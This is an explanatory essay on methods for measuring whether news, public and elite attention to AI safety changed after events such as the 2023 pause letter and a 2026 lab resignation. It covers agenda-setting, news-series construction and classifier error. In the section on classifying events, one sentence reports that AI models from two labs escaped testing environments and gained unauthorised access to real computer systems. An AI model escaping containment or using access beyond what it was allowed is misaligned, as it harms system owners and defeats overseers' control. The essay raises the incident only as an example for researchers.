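# Measuring whether attention to AI safety shifted after a high-profile event

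## What counts as a shift in attention

After a public resignation, an open letter or an alarming incident, commentators often write that the event changed the conversation about artificial intelligence (AI). Testing that claim means measuring how much attention a particular group gave to the dangers of AI before and after the event, then judging how much of the difference would have happened anyway. Most of the methods come from political scientists and communication researchers, who have worked on the same problem for issues such as crime, war and pollution since at least the early 1970s.

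AI safety here means efforts to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes or escaping human control. Three events show why attention to it is hard to measure. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter (the pause letter) asking for a six-month pause on training the largest AI systems. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X that accused both companies of gambling with people's lives (the Coxon resignation).

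Several articles made the ordinary claim about the Coxon resignation, that it drew attention to AI safety. Perrigo (2026), in the TIME article *The AI Tipping Point*, credited it with putting AI safety in the spotlight. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) credited it in the headline with having "reignited" a debate. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gave the most elaborate version. He wrote that people had been striking matches about AI risk for years, that the rising stakes of 2026 had dried out the ground, and that a fairly ordinary resignation then caught.

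These are different claims. "Spotlight" implies only that more people were looking. "Reignited" implies an earlier peak and a lull, so attention in September 2026 should look like a return to a former level. On Lambert's account, attention would already have been rising before 8 September, and much of the rise would be due to earlier causes. All three descriptions could be true even if nobody became more worried, ranked AI above the cost of living, or came to favour a law.

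### Attention, concern, salience, belief and support

Attention is how much time, space or thought a group gives an issue, whatever its opinion of it. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Five days after the resignation, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the count at 169 million views, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI. These figures measure attention, so a reader who scrolled past in disbelief counts the same as one who wrote to a senator.

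Attention can change a lot while opinion changes little. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) had small groups of American news outlets publish articles on an agreed subject in one of two similar weeks, chosen at random. Social media discussion of the wider policy area rose by 13,166 posts over the week, equal to 62.7% of one day's volume or about 9% of the whole week's. Harvard University's news account, which gives the rise simply as "more than 62 percent", says the balance of opinion in that discussion moved by several percentage points.

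Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the issue. Because the interviewer supplies the topic, concern can rise without attention rising. A parent whose teenager starts confiding in a chatbot, for example, may go from "somewhat" to "very" concerned without reading any more articles about AI. Attention can also rise without a clear change in concern. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys mostly from North America and Europe, found that awareness of AI was rising steadily, but evidence on how feelings about it were changing was mixed.

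Salience is how highly people rank an issue against all others, so an issue can lose salience just because another one has become more pressing. Gallup has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, and between 1942 and 1945 it frequently had to add "other than winning the war" to the question. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) warned that foreign affairs and the economy can dominate the answers so heavily that people leave out lesser issues that still interest them. A deep recession would push AI down such a list even if people were as worried about AI as before.

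Belief is what people take to be true, such as how likely AI is to wipe out humanity this decade. A forecaster who reads a technical report and cuts that estimate from 10% to 5% has changed a belief, but may go on reading, worrying and voting as before. Lambert wrote an essay about the resignation while believing that the probability of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing.

Finally, policy support means favouring a particular measure, and it depends partly on trust in whoever would carry it out. Dreksler and colleagues found general support for careful regulation of AI, but low to middling trust in technology companies and often little more in governments. A scandal at a regulator could therefore cut support for a licensing law without making anyone less afraid of AI. Conduct is also distinct from stated opinion. paddo noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,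 said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building.

### Whose attention, and to what

People who refer to "the conversation" usually don't say who is taking part. The general public, policymakers, company leaders and experts can each start paying attention at different times and for different reasons. Elite attention is attention from legislators, officials, company leaders and experts, who have unusual influence over the outcome. Scholars have tended to study these groups separately. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) describes two research programmes, one in media studies and one in policy studies, that could benefit from more dialogue. It identifies the difference between the public's agenda and the policymakers' agenda as one of the main things dividing them.

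The extinction statement shows how widely attention can differ between groups. Its signers included the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, yet a journalist complained in a CNN media newsletter that news organisations had treated it as just another headline, and that some major ones had left it off their home pages. This is the journalist's impression, not a count, but elites could be intensely concerned while news attention remains modest.

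A reaction to an event is weak evidence of a shift in attention, because the people who respond first to a warning tend to be the ones who were already listening. In September 2026, some people in every group reacted within days. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI safeguards, said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Amodei said he partly agreed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, but Hubinger already worked on AI safety as the head of alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). A legislator who began mentioning AI risk only after 8 September would be stronger evidence of a shift.

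The object of attention also needs a careful definition. AI safety coverage is news about catastrophic risk or loss of control, as distinct from news about AI in general, which includes share prices, data centres, homework and jobs. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles on AI one month, 50 of them on safety, and 2,000 the next month, 80 of them on safety. Safety coverage has risen by 60%, but its share of AI coverage has fallen from 5% to 4%, so the two measures support opposite conclusions about whether attention to safety grew.

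Some events are also hard to classify. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One analyst might classify these incidents as cybersecurity and another as loss of control. Whoever builds the series has to choose a classification rule before looking at the result.

### Spike, step and slope

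A shift in attention can take three basic shapes. In a spike, attention jumps and then falls back to where it was. In a step, it moves to a new level and stays there. In a change of slope, it grows or shrinks faster from the event onwards, possibly without a jump.

The invented figures below start from a steady baseline of 100 safety articles a week.

| Weeks after the event | Spike: 200 extra articles, halving every two weeks | Step: 50 extra articles, permanently | Slope: 5 more articles each week |
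|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| 4 | 150 | 150 | 120 |
| 10 | 106 | 150 | 150 |
| 26 | 100 | 150 | 230 |

An analyst who compared only week 4 with the baseline could not tell the spike from the step, and one who compared only week 10 could not tell the step from the slope. The spike looks by far the largest in the first days, when most of the commentary appears, but it produces no lasting change. Real series often combine these shapes, such as a tall spike on top of a small step.

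To separate a lasting rise from a temporary spike, the analyst must first wait for the spike to fade. At the rate in the table, an eighth of it remains after six weeks and about 3% after ten. The analyst then needs enough ordinary weeks of data to distinguish any remaining rise from noise. If weekly counts have a standard deviation of 20 articles and are independent from week to week, the difference between two averages of *n* weeks each has a standard error of 20 × √(2/*n*). For a lasting rise of 10 articles to be twice that error, *n* must be 32, or about seven months on each side of the event. A lasting rise of 50 would need only two weeks on each side. Because busy news weeks cluster, weekly counts aren't independent, and the analyst will need more data than these figures suggest.

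Slope estimates lose the most precision when the window is short. Under the same assumptions, doubling the number of weeks cuts the uncertainty in an average by a factor of 1.4 and the uncertainty in a slope by a factor of 2.8. A year of data from before the event is a sensible minimum because it covers one full cycle of holidays and legislative recesses. With two years, the analyst can check whether the pattern repeats.

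By 5 December 2026, less than thirteen weeks had passed since the Coxon resignation. That is long enough to see a short spike fade or to detect a large step change, but too short to establish a modest one. For spring 2023 there are years of later data, but each added year also includes other events that could have moved attention. For concern and salience, good data from before the event are often lacking. Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies, which ask comparable samples the same questions over time, among the critical gaps in research on AI opinion.

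### Agenda-setting

The classic reason to expect news coverage to affect public priorities is agenda-setting, the hypothesis that the emphasis news media place on an issue influences how important the public thinks it is. It does not imply that the media decide which side people take.

McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), tested the agenda-setting idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered voters who had not firmly decided how to vote to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they coded the political content of the nine sources that supplied almost all of the local political news: four local newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the NBC and CBS evening broadcasts. The correlation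 between voters' emphasis and the media's was .967 for major news items and .979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

Those startling numbers should be partly discounted. The paper's breakdown of coverage names only five main issues, so the match may rest on very few points. The correlation on major items also ranged from .96 for the *New York Times* to .30 for *Time* and *Newsweek*. Above all, the study compared two groups' priorities during one campaign and did not track whether voters' priorities changed after coverage rose or fell. McCombs and Shaw themselves wrote that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting.

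They answered the objection that voters and journalists were responding to the same events. Few voters ever see a candidate in person, they argued, so most could observe the campaign only through the news. This argument is weaker for AI, because many people now use AI tools themselves and Coxon's posts reached a vast audience directly on X. If coverage and concern rise together after such an event, the event may have caused both.

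Later work supports agenda-setting as a tendency whose strength varies. Ten years on, Iyengar and colleagues (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, described the evidence as mixed and researchers as divided over the direction of causation, so they turned to experiments. King, Schneer and White addressed direction by randomizing publication and then measuring the public discussion that followed, though discussion is closer to attention than to salience. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, ran four experiments with a major outlet on what citizens know and think, and their title describes the influence as limited. *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (University of Kansas, 2018) reports on research in 16 nations, which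 found that the strength of the effect was associated with people's age, education and ideology, and with a country's economic development and media freedom. There is therefore no standard way to convert a rise in articles into a rise in public priority.

### The issue-attention cycle

Agenda-setting concerns how attention passes from the media to the public. The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked what happens to it over time. Downs argued that American public attention seldom stays fixed on one domestic problem for long, even a crucial and unsolved one, and that it tends to pass through five stages:

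1. **The pre-problem stage.** The problem exists and alarms some experts and interest groups, but most of the public has not noticed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events bring the problem to public notice, and people are eager to solve it.
3. **Realizing the cost of significant progress.** People learn what a solution would require, and from whom.
4. **Gradual decline of public interest.**
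5. **The post-problem stage.** Attention settles at a lower level, though usually above where it stood before the discovery.

Downs predicted a spike with a small step underneath. He based the prediction on his own perception of the environmental issue rather than a measured series, so Peters and Hogwood set out to test it. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had at least one clear peak decade. In the areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, activity averaged 66% higher afterwards, so government attention fell after the peak, but not to its old level.

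The 66% figure deserves some caution. Their last "decade" covers twelve and a half years and their first covers under seven, which inflates later activity. Transportation, one of the five areas they list as markedly busier after its peak than before, had about 2.2 changes a year before the peak decade and 1.8 after it. Education is also on the list, but their table puts its peak in the final period, so there is no later period to compare. The other three areas, defence, international affairs and welfare, still show the rise when changes are counted per year, so the finding holds for fewer areas than they list. It also concerns government organisations, which persist once created. Public attention has no such institutions to sustain it and may fall back further.

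Peters and Hogwood also compared when government activity peaked with when public concern peaked, as measured by Gallup's question about the most important problem. Both peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve policy areas, while government activity peaked a decade later in four and a decade earlier in one. An analyst who looks for a policy response only in the month after an event may therefore miss it, though data grouped by decade cannot show whether the usual lag is two months or eight years.

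They found one large exception to the cycle. Attention to energy crises and wars, such as the Second World War, does not fade on Downs's schedule, because the events themselves keep drawing attention. AI risk might follow either pattern. Attention after a single warning would plausibly follow the ordinary cycle, while a run of serious incidents could keep attention high for as long as the incidents continued. Observers would then wrongly credit the first warning with attention that the later incidents sustained.

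## Turning news coverage into a time series

News coverage is the usual evidence that an event shifted attention, because newspapers publish every day and their archives go back decades. To turn an archive into a time series, an analyst chooses outlets, writes a search query, removes duplicates and picks a total to divide the article count by. The analyst then separates the articles about AI safety from the rest, checks this classification against articles coded by hand, and plots the result. Each of these choices can change the size of the measured shift, and some can change its direction.

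### Outlets and queries

The choice of outlets determines whose attention the series measures. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) reports a June 2023 search of the news database Nexis for articles mentioning AI together with "existential risk". The search found over 2,000 articles since 2005 in all English-language news and only about 200 in UK newspapers. The UK set is a better guide to what British readers saw, but it averages about one article a month, far too few for a weekly series.

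*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India, to reflect the news that most people see. It excludes sites that require a subscription, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) uses only the *New York Times*. A single newspaper gives a consistent series, but one editor's new interest in AI can look like a national trend.

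Outlets also differ in how they cover AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found a cautionary slant in North American stories about AI, and linked it to a more general negativity in the region's news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covers 27 countries, found existential risks in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. If a database adds American or right-leaning outlets halfway through the period, coverage of existential risk can appear to grow even if no outlet has changed its coverage. It is safest to fix the list of outlets at the start.

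The next step is to choose the query, and "AI" is an awkward search term. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, accepted "AI" only in capitals, to avoid the surname Ai and web addresses ending in ".ai", and left out "LLM" because it can also mean a Master of Laws degree. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, had to allow for the *New York Times* spelling "A.I.", the French verb form "ai", and headlines in which "Bard" meant Shakespeare rather than Google's chatbot.

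The order in which a database applies AND and OR can also change how many articles a search returns. Nerlich's query joined its terms with AND and OR but had no brackets. A database that applied AND first would have returned every article containing "artificial intelligence", whether or not it mentioned existential risk. The modest total suggests that Nexis applied OR first.

A more serious mistake is to search for words that the event introduced. Sanguinetti and Palomo compared headlines from the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT, and their query included the word "ChatGPT". No headline could have matched that word before the launch, so the query itself produced some of the fivefold rise they found. Similarly, matches for "Coxon" would jump sharply in September 2026 whether or not journalists wrote more about AI safety. The query should use only terms that were already in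 use throughout the baseline.

Researchers can find such terms in articles already known to be relevant. For their six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) extracted 31 frequent phrases from *New York Times* articles on AI and added nine more from 2,724 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures. Fast and Horvitz deliberately searched too widely, adding "robot" to their terms, because they planned to remove irrelevant passages later. A wide query takes more work because readers have to remove the false matches, but they can't recover relevant articles that a narrow query misses.

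### Duplicates and denominators

Raw search results need heavy cleaning. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 articles and removed 61% of them: 132 that were not in English, 4,827 complete or near-complete duplicates, and 4,525 that did not mention AI in their main text. Some duplicates appeared because the researchers ran three overlapping searches on each site, and others because publishers reissued old articles under new headlines. The choice to keep or remove syndicated copies of an agency story that ran in many outlets depends on whether the series should measure editors' decisions or readers' exposure.

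The cleaned count still needs a point of comparison. In the invented example below, the outlets publish 100,000 stories a week in both periods.

| | Before the event | After the event | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI stories per week | 2,000 | 8,000 | ×4 |
| AI safety stories per week | 100 | 400 | ×4 |
| AI safety as a share of all news | 0.1% | 0.4% | ×4 |
| AI safety as a share of AI coverage | 5% | 5% | none |

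The count measures how much there was to read about AI safety, while the share of all news measures how much of the news AI safety took up. Both quadrupled here only because total output stayed the same. If the database had doubled to 200,000 stories, the count would still have quadrupled, but the share would only have doubled.

The share of AI coverage, by contrast, measures how often journalists wrote about safety when they wrote about AI. In the example, this share did not change, because safety coverage and AI coverage as a whole both grew fourfold. The first two figures could support a claim that a resignation made AI safety more prominent. To show that it turned the discussion of AI towards safety, the share of AI coverage would have had to rise.

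The share of AI coverage that is about safety partly controls for a general boom in AI news, which makes it useful for testing whether an event shifted attention. But it can hide a real increase in safety coverage. For example, if AI companies' stock prices crash in the same week as a public warning, the financial stories add to the denominator.

Counts and shares diverge in practice too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, monitors news reports about AI incidents and hazards. It observed that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention, yet had fallen as a share of all AI news. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) shows a milder version of the problem in company annual reports. The number of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 28 to 643. But the collection had also grown, so the share rose about fifteenfold, from 2.8% to 41.2%,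 and quoting the count alone would overstate the change by about half.

### Keywords, human coders and language models

Matching words is the easiest way to find articles about AI risk. Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for those with at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words related to risk, such as "danger", "fear" and "crisis". The search found 7,787 articles. Their share of the newspaper's output rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

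That is a large rise, but a story about an AI company would also match if it mentioned fear of a recession. Shen therefore used a statistical model to sort the articles into 18 topics, based on which words tended to occur together, and read the 20 most typical articles in each. Shen dropped the four topics in which no more than three of the 20 discussed a harm from AI and kept those in which at least five did, so many irrelevant articles may remain.

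Shen then compared the 14 remaining topics with a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk, and the kind that covers system safety and failures received no weight. The newspaper did publish such stories, including one on a "Godfather of AI" and human extinction, but they did not form a topic that the method could detect. The topic that Shen's method matched to misinformation peaked when the newspaper covered AI laws, executive orders and companies' safety commitments. The rise to 7.70% therefore suggests that coverage of AI risk in a very broad sense grew, but it is poor evidence about AI safety coverage.

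Human readers can apply a narrower definition. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read all 318 opinion pieces they found mentioning AI in leading Swedish newspapers and judged that only 74 were really about AI. They coded a piece as concerning risk only if risk was part of its core argument. Fast and Horvitz paid three online workers to label each of more than 8,000 paragraphs. Workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Such disagreement limits the accuracy of any series, because an automatic classifier can hardly be more accurate than the labels used to judge it.

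Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now make it practical to read every article. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a definition of an AI impact and had it screen 31,252 articles, summarise the negative impacts, and assign each to a risk category. Bruinsma and colleagues briefly tried Google's Gemma model on their Swedish articles and found its risk coding unreliable. By 2026 Shen was using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, as a second reader, and personally settled every case where their readings differed.

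Those early failures are a poor guide to what current models can do, but switching to a better model partway through the period can make a change in the coding look like a change in the news. This can happen if an analyst codes articles from the spring with one model and articles from the autumn with its successor. The analyst can avoid this by using the same model and instructions for the whole period, and recoding the older articles whenever the model changes.

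Automatic tone scores cannot replace this kind of classification. The OECD's *Event Registry data* notes describe a method that scores an article's tone from the emotional value of the words in its first five sentences. An article that opens with five cheerful sentences about a robot and then discusses human extinction would be scored as positive.

### Precision, recall and the correction for error

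The analyst needs to know how often the coding is wrong, whoever does it. Precision is the share of flagged articles that are about AI safety. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of AI safety articles that the classifier flags. If it flags 100 articles, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 40 about AI safety, its precision is 80% and its recall is 80 out of 120, or 67%.

Improving precision usually worsens recall. Fast and Horvitz measured this for paragraphs about military uses of AI. When they accepted a label that at least one of the three workers had chosen, precision was 81% and recall was 100%. Requiring two workers to agree raised precision to 100% but cut recall to 59%, and requiring all three cut recall to 18%. The 100% recall is inflated because they looked for true cases only among paragraphs that at least one worker had labelled. They chose the one-vote rule, partly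 because some concerns were so rare that a stricter rule would have left little to study.

Many papers report only the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. Allaham and colleagues compared GPT-4o's risk categories with human labels in both of their 2025 studies. The average F1 was 0.90 in the six-country study, which used seven categories. It was 0.60 in the 27-country study, which used a different and more detailed scheme, although two human coders using that scheme had agreed almost perfectly. The same model did well with one scheme and only moderately with the other, so an analyst can't assume that an accuracy figure from another study applies to their own.

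Error rates can also be used to repair the series. This takes one more quantity, specificity, which is the share of articles *not* about AI safety that the classifier correctly leaves alone. The flagged articles consist of real ones that it caught and other articles that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

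**true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the earlier example, 400 of the 8,000 weekly AI stories are about safety. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% would catch 320 of those 400 and wrongly flag 3% of the other 7,600, which is 228. It would flag 548 stories in total, or 6.85% of AI stories, and more than two in five of the flagged stories would be mistakes. The formula recovers the true share: (0.0685 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0385 / 0.77 = 5%.

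Without the correction, real changes look smaller than they are because the number of false alarms stays nearly constant. Suppose the number of safety stories doubles to 800 while the total stays at 8,000. The classifier now flags 640 stories correctly and 216 by mistake, so its count rises from 548 to 856. That is an increase of 56%, while the true increase is 100%.

The correction depends on the estimate of specificity, which has to be very precise when the subject is rare. A hand-coded sample of 300 AI stories, a common size, would contain about 285 that are not about safety, giving a margin of error on specificity of about two percentage points either way. The corrected share of AI coverage that is about safety could then be anywhere from 2.5%, if the true specificity were 95%, to 7.4%, if it were 99%.

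Changes over time are much easier to estimate, because the uncertainty about false alarms affects both periods equally and almost cancels out. When the flagged share rises from 6.85% to 10.7%, as in the doubling above, the corrected rise is 5.1 percentage points if specificity is 95% and 4.9 points if it is 99%.

Classification error cancels out of a before-and-after comparison only if the classifier makes the same kinds of error in both periods. If a shift in journalists' vocabulary lowers specificity from 97% to 95%, the share of articles flagged will rise by almost two percentage points even with no new safety coverage. The analyst should therefore hand-code a sample from each period. Many published studies check one pooled sample, which is enough for describing coverage but not for testing whether an event changed it.

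### What the published series show

The longest of these series, now mainly of historical interest, is Fast and Horvitz's, which covers more than three million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. AI's share of all articles fell from 1987, at the start of an AI winter (a slump in the field), reached its lowest level in 1995, and climbed steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz measured specific worries as a share of AI articles instead. On that measure, fear of losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s, but the increase is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year.

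They also found two to three times as much optimistic coverage as pessimistic coverage. Later research broadly agrees. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a review of 30 studies, most of which found a strong rise in AI reporting and largely positive evaluations of the technology. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found a more cautious tone and a focus on everyday uses and current effects. Neither kind of coverage has much to do with catastrophic risk, so a rise in AI coverage should never be used as a measure of a rise in AI safety coverage.

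Ryazanov and colleagues come closest to testing whether coverage changed after an event. They analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Coverage rose just over sixfold, from an average of 132 articles a month before the launch to 842 after it, although their abstract describes the rise as tenfold. To find talk of danger, they used software that tags each sentence with the types of situation it describes, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related tag rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

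Those percentages work out to roughly 300 articles mentioning danger before the launch and 2,260 after it. The count grew more than sevenfold while the share grew by about a fifth, so most of the extra talk of danger came from the overall growth in AI news. The rise in the share is also partly an artefact, because the average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, which gave later articles more chances to include an alarming sentence. The share of all tags that concerned danger, which does not depend on article length, still rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, so there was probably a real but modest shift in emphasis.

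The kind of danger matters as well. Two people coded 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand and found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud, abuse and other misuse of particular applications, and much of the rest came from vague references to AI's risks. Little of the increase fits a strict definition of AI safety coverage.

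Ryazanov and colleagues state that they do not establish formal causality between ChatGPT's release and any change in language. Their design could not do so, because it averages over the six months after the launch, a period that also includes the pause letter and, at the very end, the extinction statement. They also note signs that Google Search, which they used to find the articles, favours recent pages, and this would inflate the later count.

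Bruinsma and colleagues sorted 74 Swedish opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 by the kind of risk they argued about. They found 31 about concrete, short-term risks such as biased facial recognition, 11 about hypothetical or existential long-term risks, and 32 about no risk. From early 2023 the short-term pieces increased sharply and the long-term ones only modestly. A search for "AI risk" would have combined the two and shown a clear jump, most of it unrelated to catastrophe. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces, so a change in that one person's output could look like a change in Swedish attention to existential risk.

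Sanguinetti and Palomo's "AI anxiety" index is harder to interpret because a headline can score as anxious without mentioning any risk. The index combines nine features of each headline into a single score. Some concern danger or the portrayal of AI as a person, but others are marks of clickbait, such as pronouns, easy words and uncertainty about the future. The sample was 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers, 273 from before ChatGPT's launch and 1,409 from after it. The index rose by 10.59% overall after the launch, with a 61.41% rise in regional newspapers and a 6.82% fall in national ones.

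Much of the sharp regional increase may come from a change in the mix of newspapers. The Spanish regional paper La Voz de Galicia had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers. The study's growth rates imply that it supplied about three quarters of the regional headlines before the launch and only about a third afterwards, as other regional papers covered AI more. One of those papers, the Manchester Evening News, had the highest score. If the group figure pools all the headlines, it would have risen even if every newspaper had kept the same style. Four of the five regional papers had increases of between 16% and 59%, all below the group figure, which is consistent with such a shift. Reporting each outlet separately, or giving each a fixed weight, avoids the problem.

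The 2025 cross-national studies have far more articles, but Allaham and colleagues pooled everything from January 2022 to October 2024, so they can compare countries but can't show whether coverage changed after any event. In the 27-country study, 7.24% of the 16,312 articles that reported a negative impact of AI mentioned an existential risk. Those articles were about 2.8% of all 42,853 AI articles in the sample. In the six-country study, 20.0% of the American articles fell under "AI system safety, failures, & limitations".

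The gap between 7% and 20% is largely due to different definitions. The broader category includes both chatbots with weak safeguards, which left-leaning American outlets tended to write about, and machines that wipe out humanity, which right-leaning outlets tended to write about. Two newspapers could therefore have the same score in this category while covering almost nothing in common. The samples are also incomplete. For the six-country study, the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up walls.

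The OECD's monitor is one of the few series that reach 2026. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) uses it to follow 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety and synthetic media, and sorts them by whether their share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. The monitor covers reported incidents and hazards, so a resignation or an open letter might barely show up in it.

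The choice of plot can hide or distort a shift in attention. Bruinsma and colleagues plotted the cumulative number of articles, which can never fall, so a complete loss of interest would appear only as a flat line. Fast and Horvitz used yearly totals, which would hide a three-week spike. A five-week moving average centred on each week starts to rise two weeks before a sudden jump, making it look as though attention was already growing. The best plot for testing an event shows unsmoothed weekly values, with the date marked and the count and both shares in separate panels. None of the studies above provides such a plot of AI safety coverage through September 2026, so testing the Coxon resignation this way will require building a new series.

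## Why news counts mislead

A weekly series of news coverage can still give the wrong answer about whether attention shifted after the Coxon resignation, even if it uses a fixed list of outlets, a sound denominator and a classifier tested on articles from before and after the event. The remaining errors come from how news organisations work and from the archives that store their articles.

### One story, many copies

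On 8 October 2026 the Associated Press (AP), which supplies stories to other outlets, published *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The story reports a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre AP runs with the research organisation NORC. Web searches find at least eight copies: on Netscape's news portal, the Bangor Daily News, KTVN (Nevada television), the Winnipeg Free Press, WGAU (Georgia radio), Scripps News, WCCB (Charlotte television) and Fortune. A raw count would record these copies of one story as eight AI stories.

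The safest way to remove the copies automatically is to compare their body text, because tags, headlines and author names can all miss some. Many web pages carry a hidden "canonical" tag, which gives the address of the original version. The tags at the Bangor Daily News and KTVN point to two different forms of the AP's address, so a program that looked for identical tags would keep both. The Winnipeg Free Press, WGAU, Scripps News, WCCB and Fortune each tag their own page as the original. Matching headlines would miss Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which has the AP's byline but a new title. Matching authors could miss the copy at WCCB, where one of the author tags names Richard Groves. WCCB also published its copy on 10 October, so the same story adds to a daily series on two dates.

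Reprinting always raises the article count. It exaggerates the *change* after an event only if outlets reprint each story more often than before, which seems likely when a subject is suddenly in demand. It also makes the count vary more from week to week. If an average week has 100 independent safety articles, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about √100, or 10. If those 100 articles are 12.5 stories with eight copies each, the standard deviation is 8 × √12.5, or about 28. An analyst who treated the copies as independent could easily mistake an ordinary busy week for a shift. Analysts can address these problems by grouping the copies and reporting both the number of distinct stories and the average number of copies per story.

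Text matching can't detect when differently worded articles cover the same poll. Laguerre (2026), in *AP-NORC Poll*, covered the same survey for the Utica Phoenix under a different headline and byline. An earlier poll, YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), led to an article on TechRadar and to Çelebi (2026), *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*. These articles belong in a count of attention because journalists decided separately to write them, but their timing depended on the pollsters' schedules. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC interviewed people from 24 to 28 September, and the articles appeared exactly a month after the Coxon resignation. Tagging each article with the poll, report or incident that prompted it would show how much of October's coverage came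 from a handful of releases.

Some news databases undercount coverage because they omit wire stories. Pacific Standard's *The Blind Spot of Search Engines* describes a 2008 paper by David Weaver and Bruce Bimber, who pointed out that LexisNexis, a commercial news archive, left out wire stories that newspapers had printed. Such an archive would have no record of an AP story that a newspaper ran on its front page. Comparing a baseline from that archive with later months from the open web would show a jump in coverage even if coverage had not changed.

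### Archives that grow, shrink and break

News counts can shift because the archive itself changes. GDELT, a free database that processes news from around the world, has no records for 1,665 consecutive fifteen-minute batches between 14 June and 2 July 2025. *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) tentatively attributes the gap to a failure at Google Cloud. The gap lasted more than 17 days, so a total for June 2025 would omit more than half of the month. If June 2025 were in the baseline, any later rise in coverage would look too large. A similar gap just after an event would hide a real rise.

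Klimin rebuilt part of the record from web archives, recovering 281,620 articles, or about 14% of what GDELT would normally have held. The sample is useful for studying what the news was about, but Klimin warns that it can't support exhaustive counts. Days in the gap are best marked as missing, not zero. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, also reported "significant concerns" about the quality of GDELT's data.

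Media Cloud, a free archive run by academics and a nonprofit, has changed more gradually. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the archive added large batches of outlets in 2013 and 2017, and that its volume of stories has fallen since 2022 for unconfirmed reasons. It suggests that publishers may have tightened access to their sites because of generative AI. If so, comparing counts of AI safety stories from spring 2023 and autumn 2026 would understate growth. Dividing each count by the total number of stories in the archive for the same period helps, but not if the outlets that dropped out wrote about AI more than the ones that stayed.

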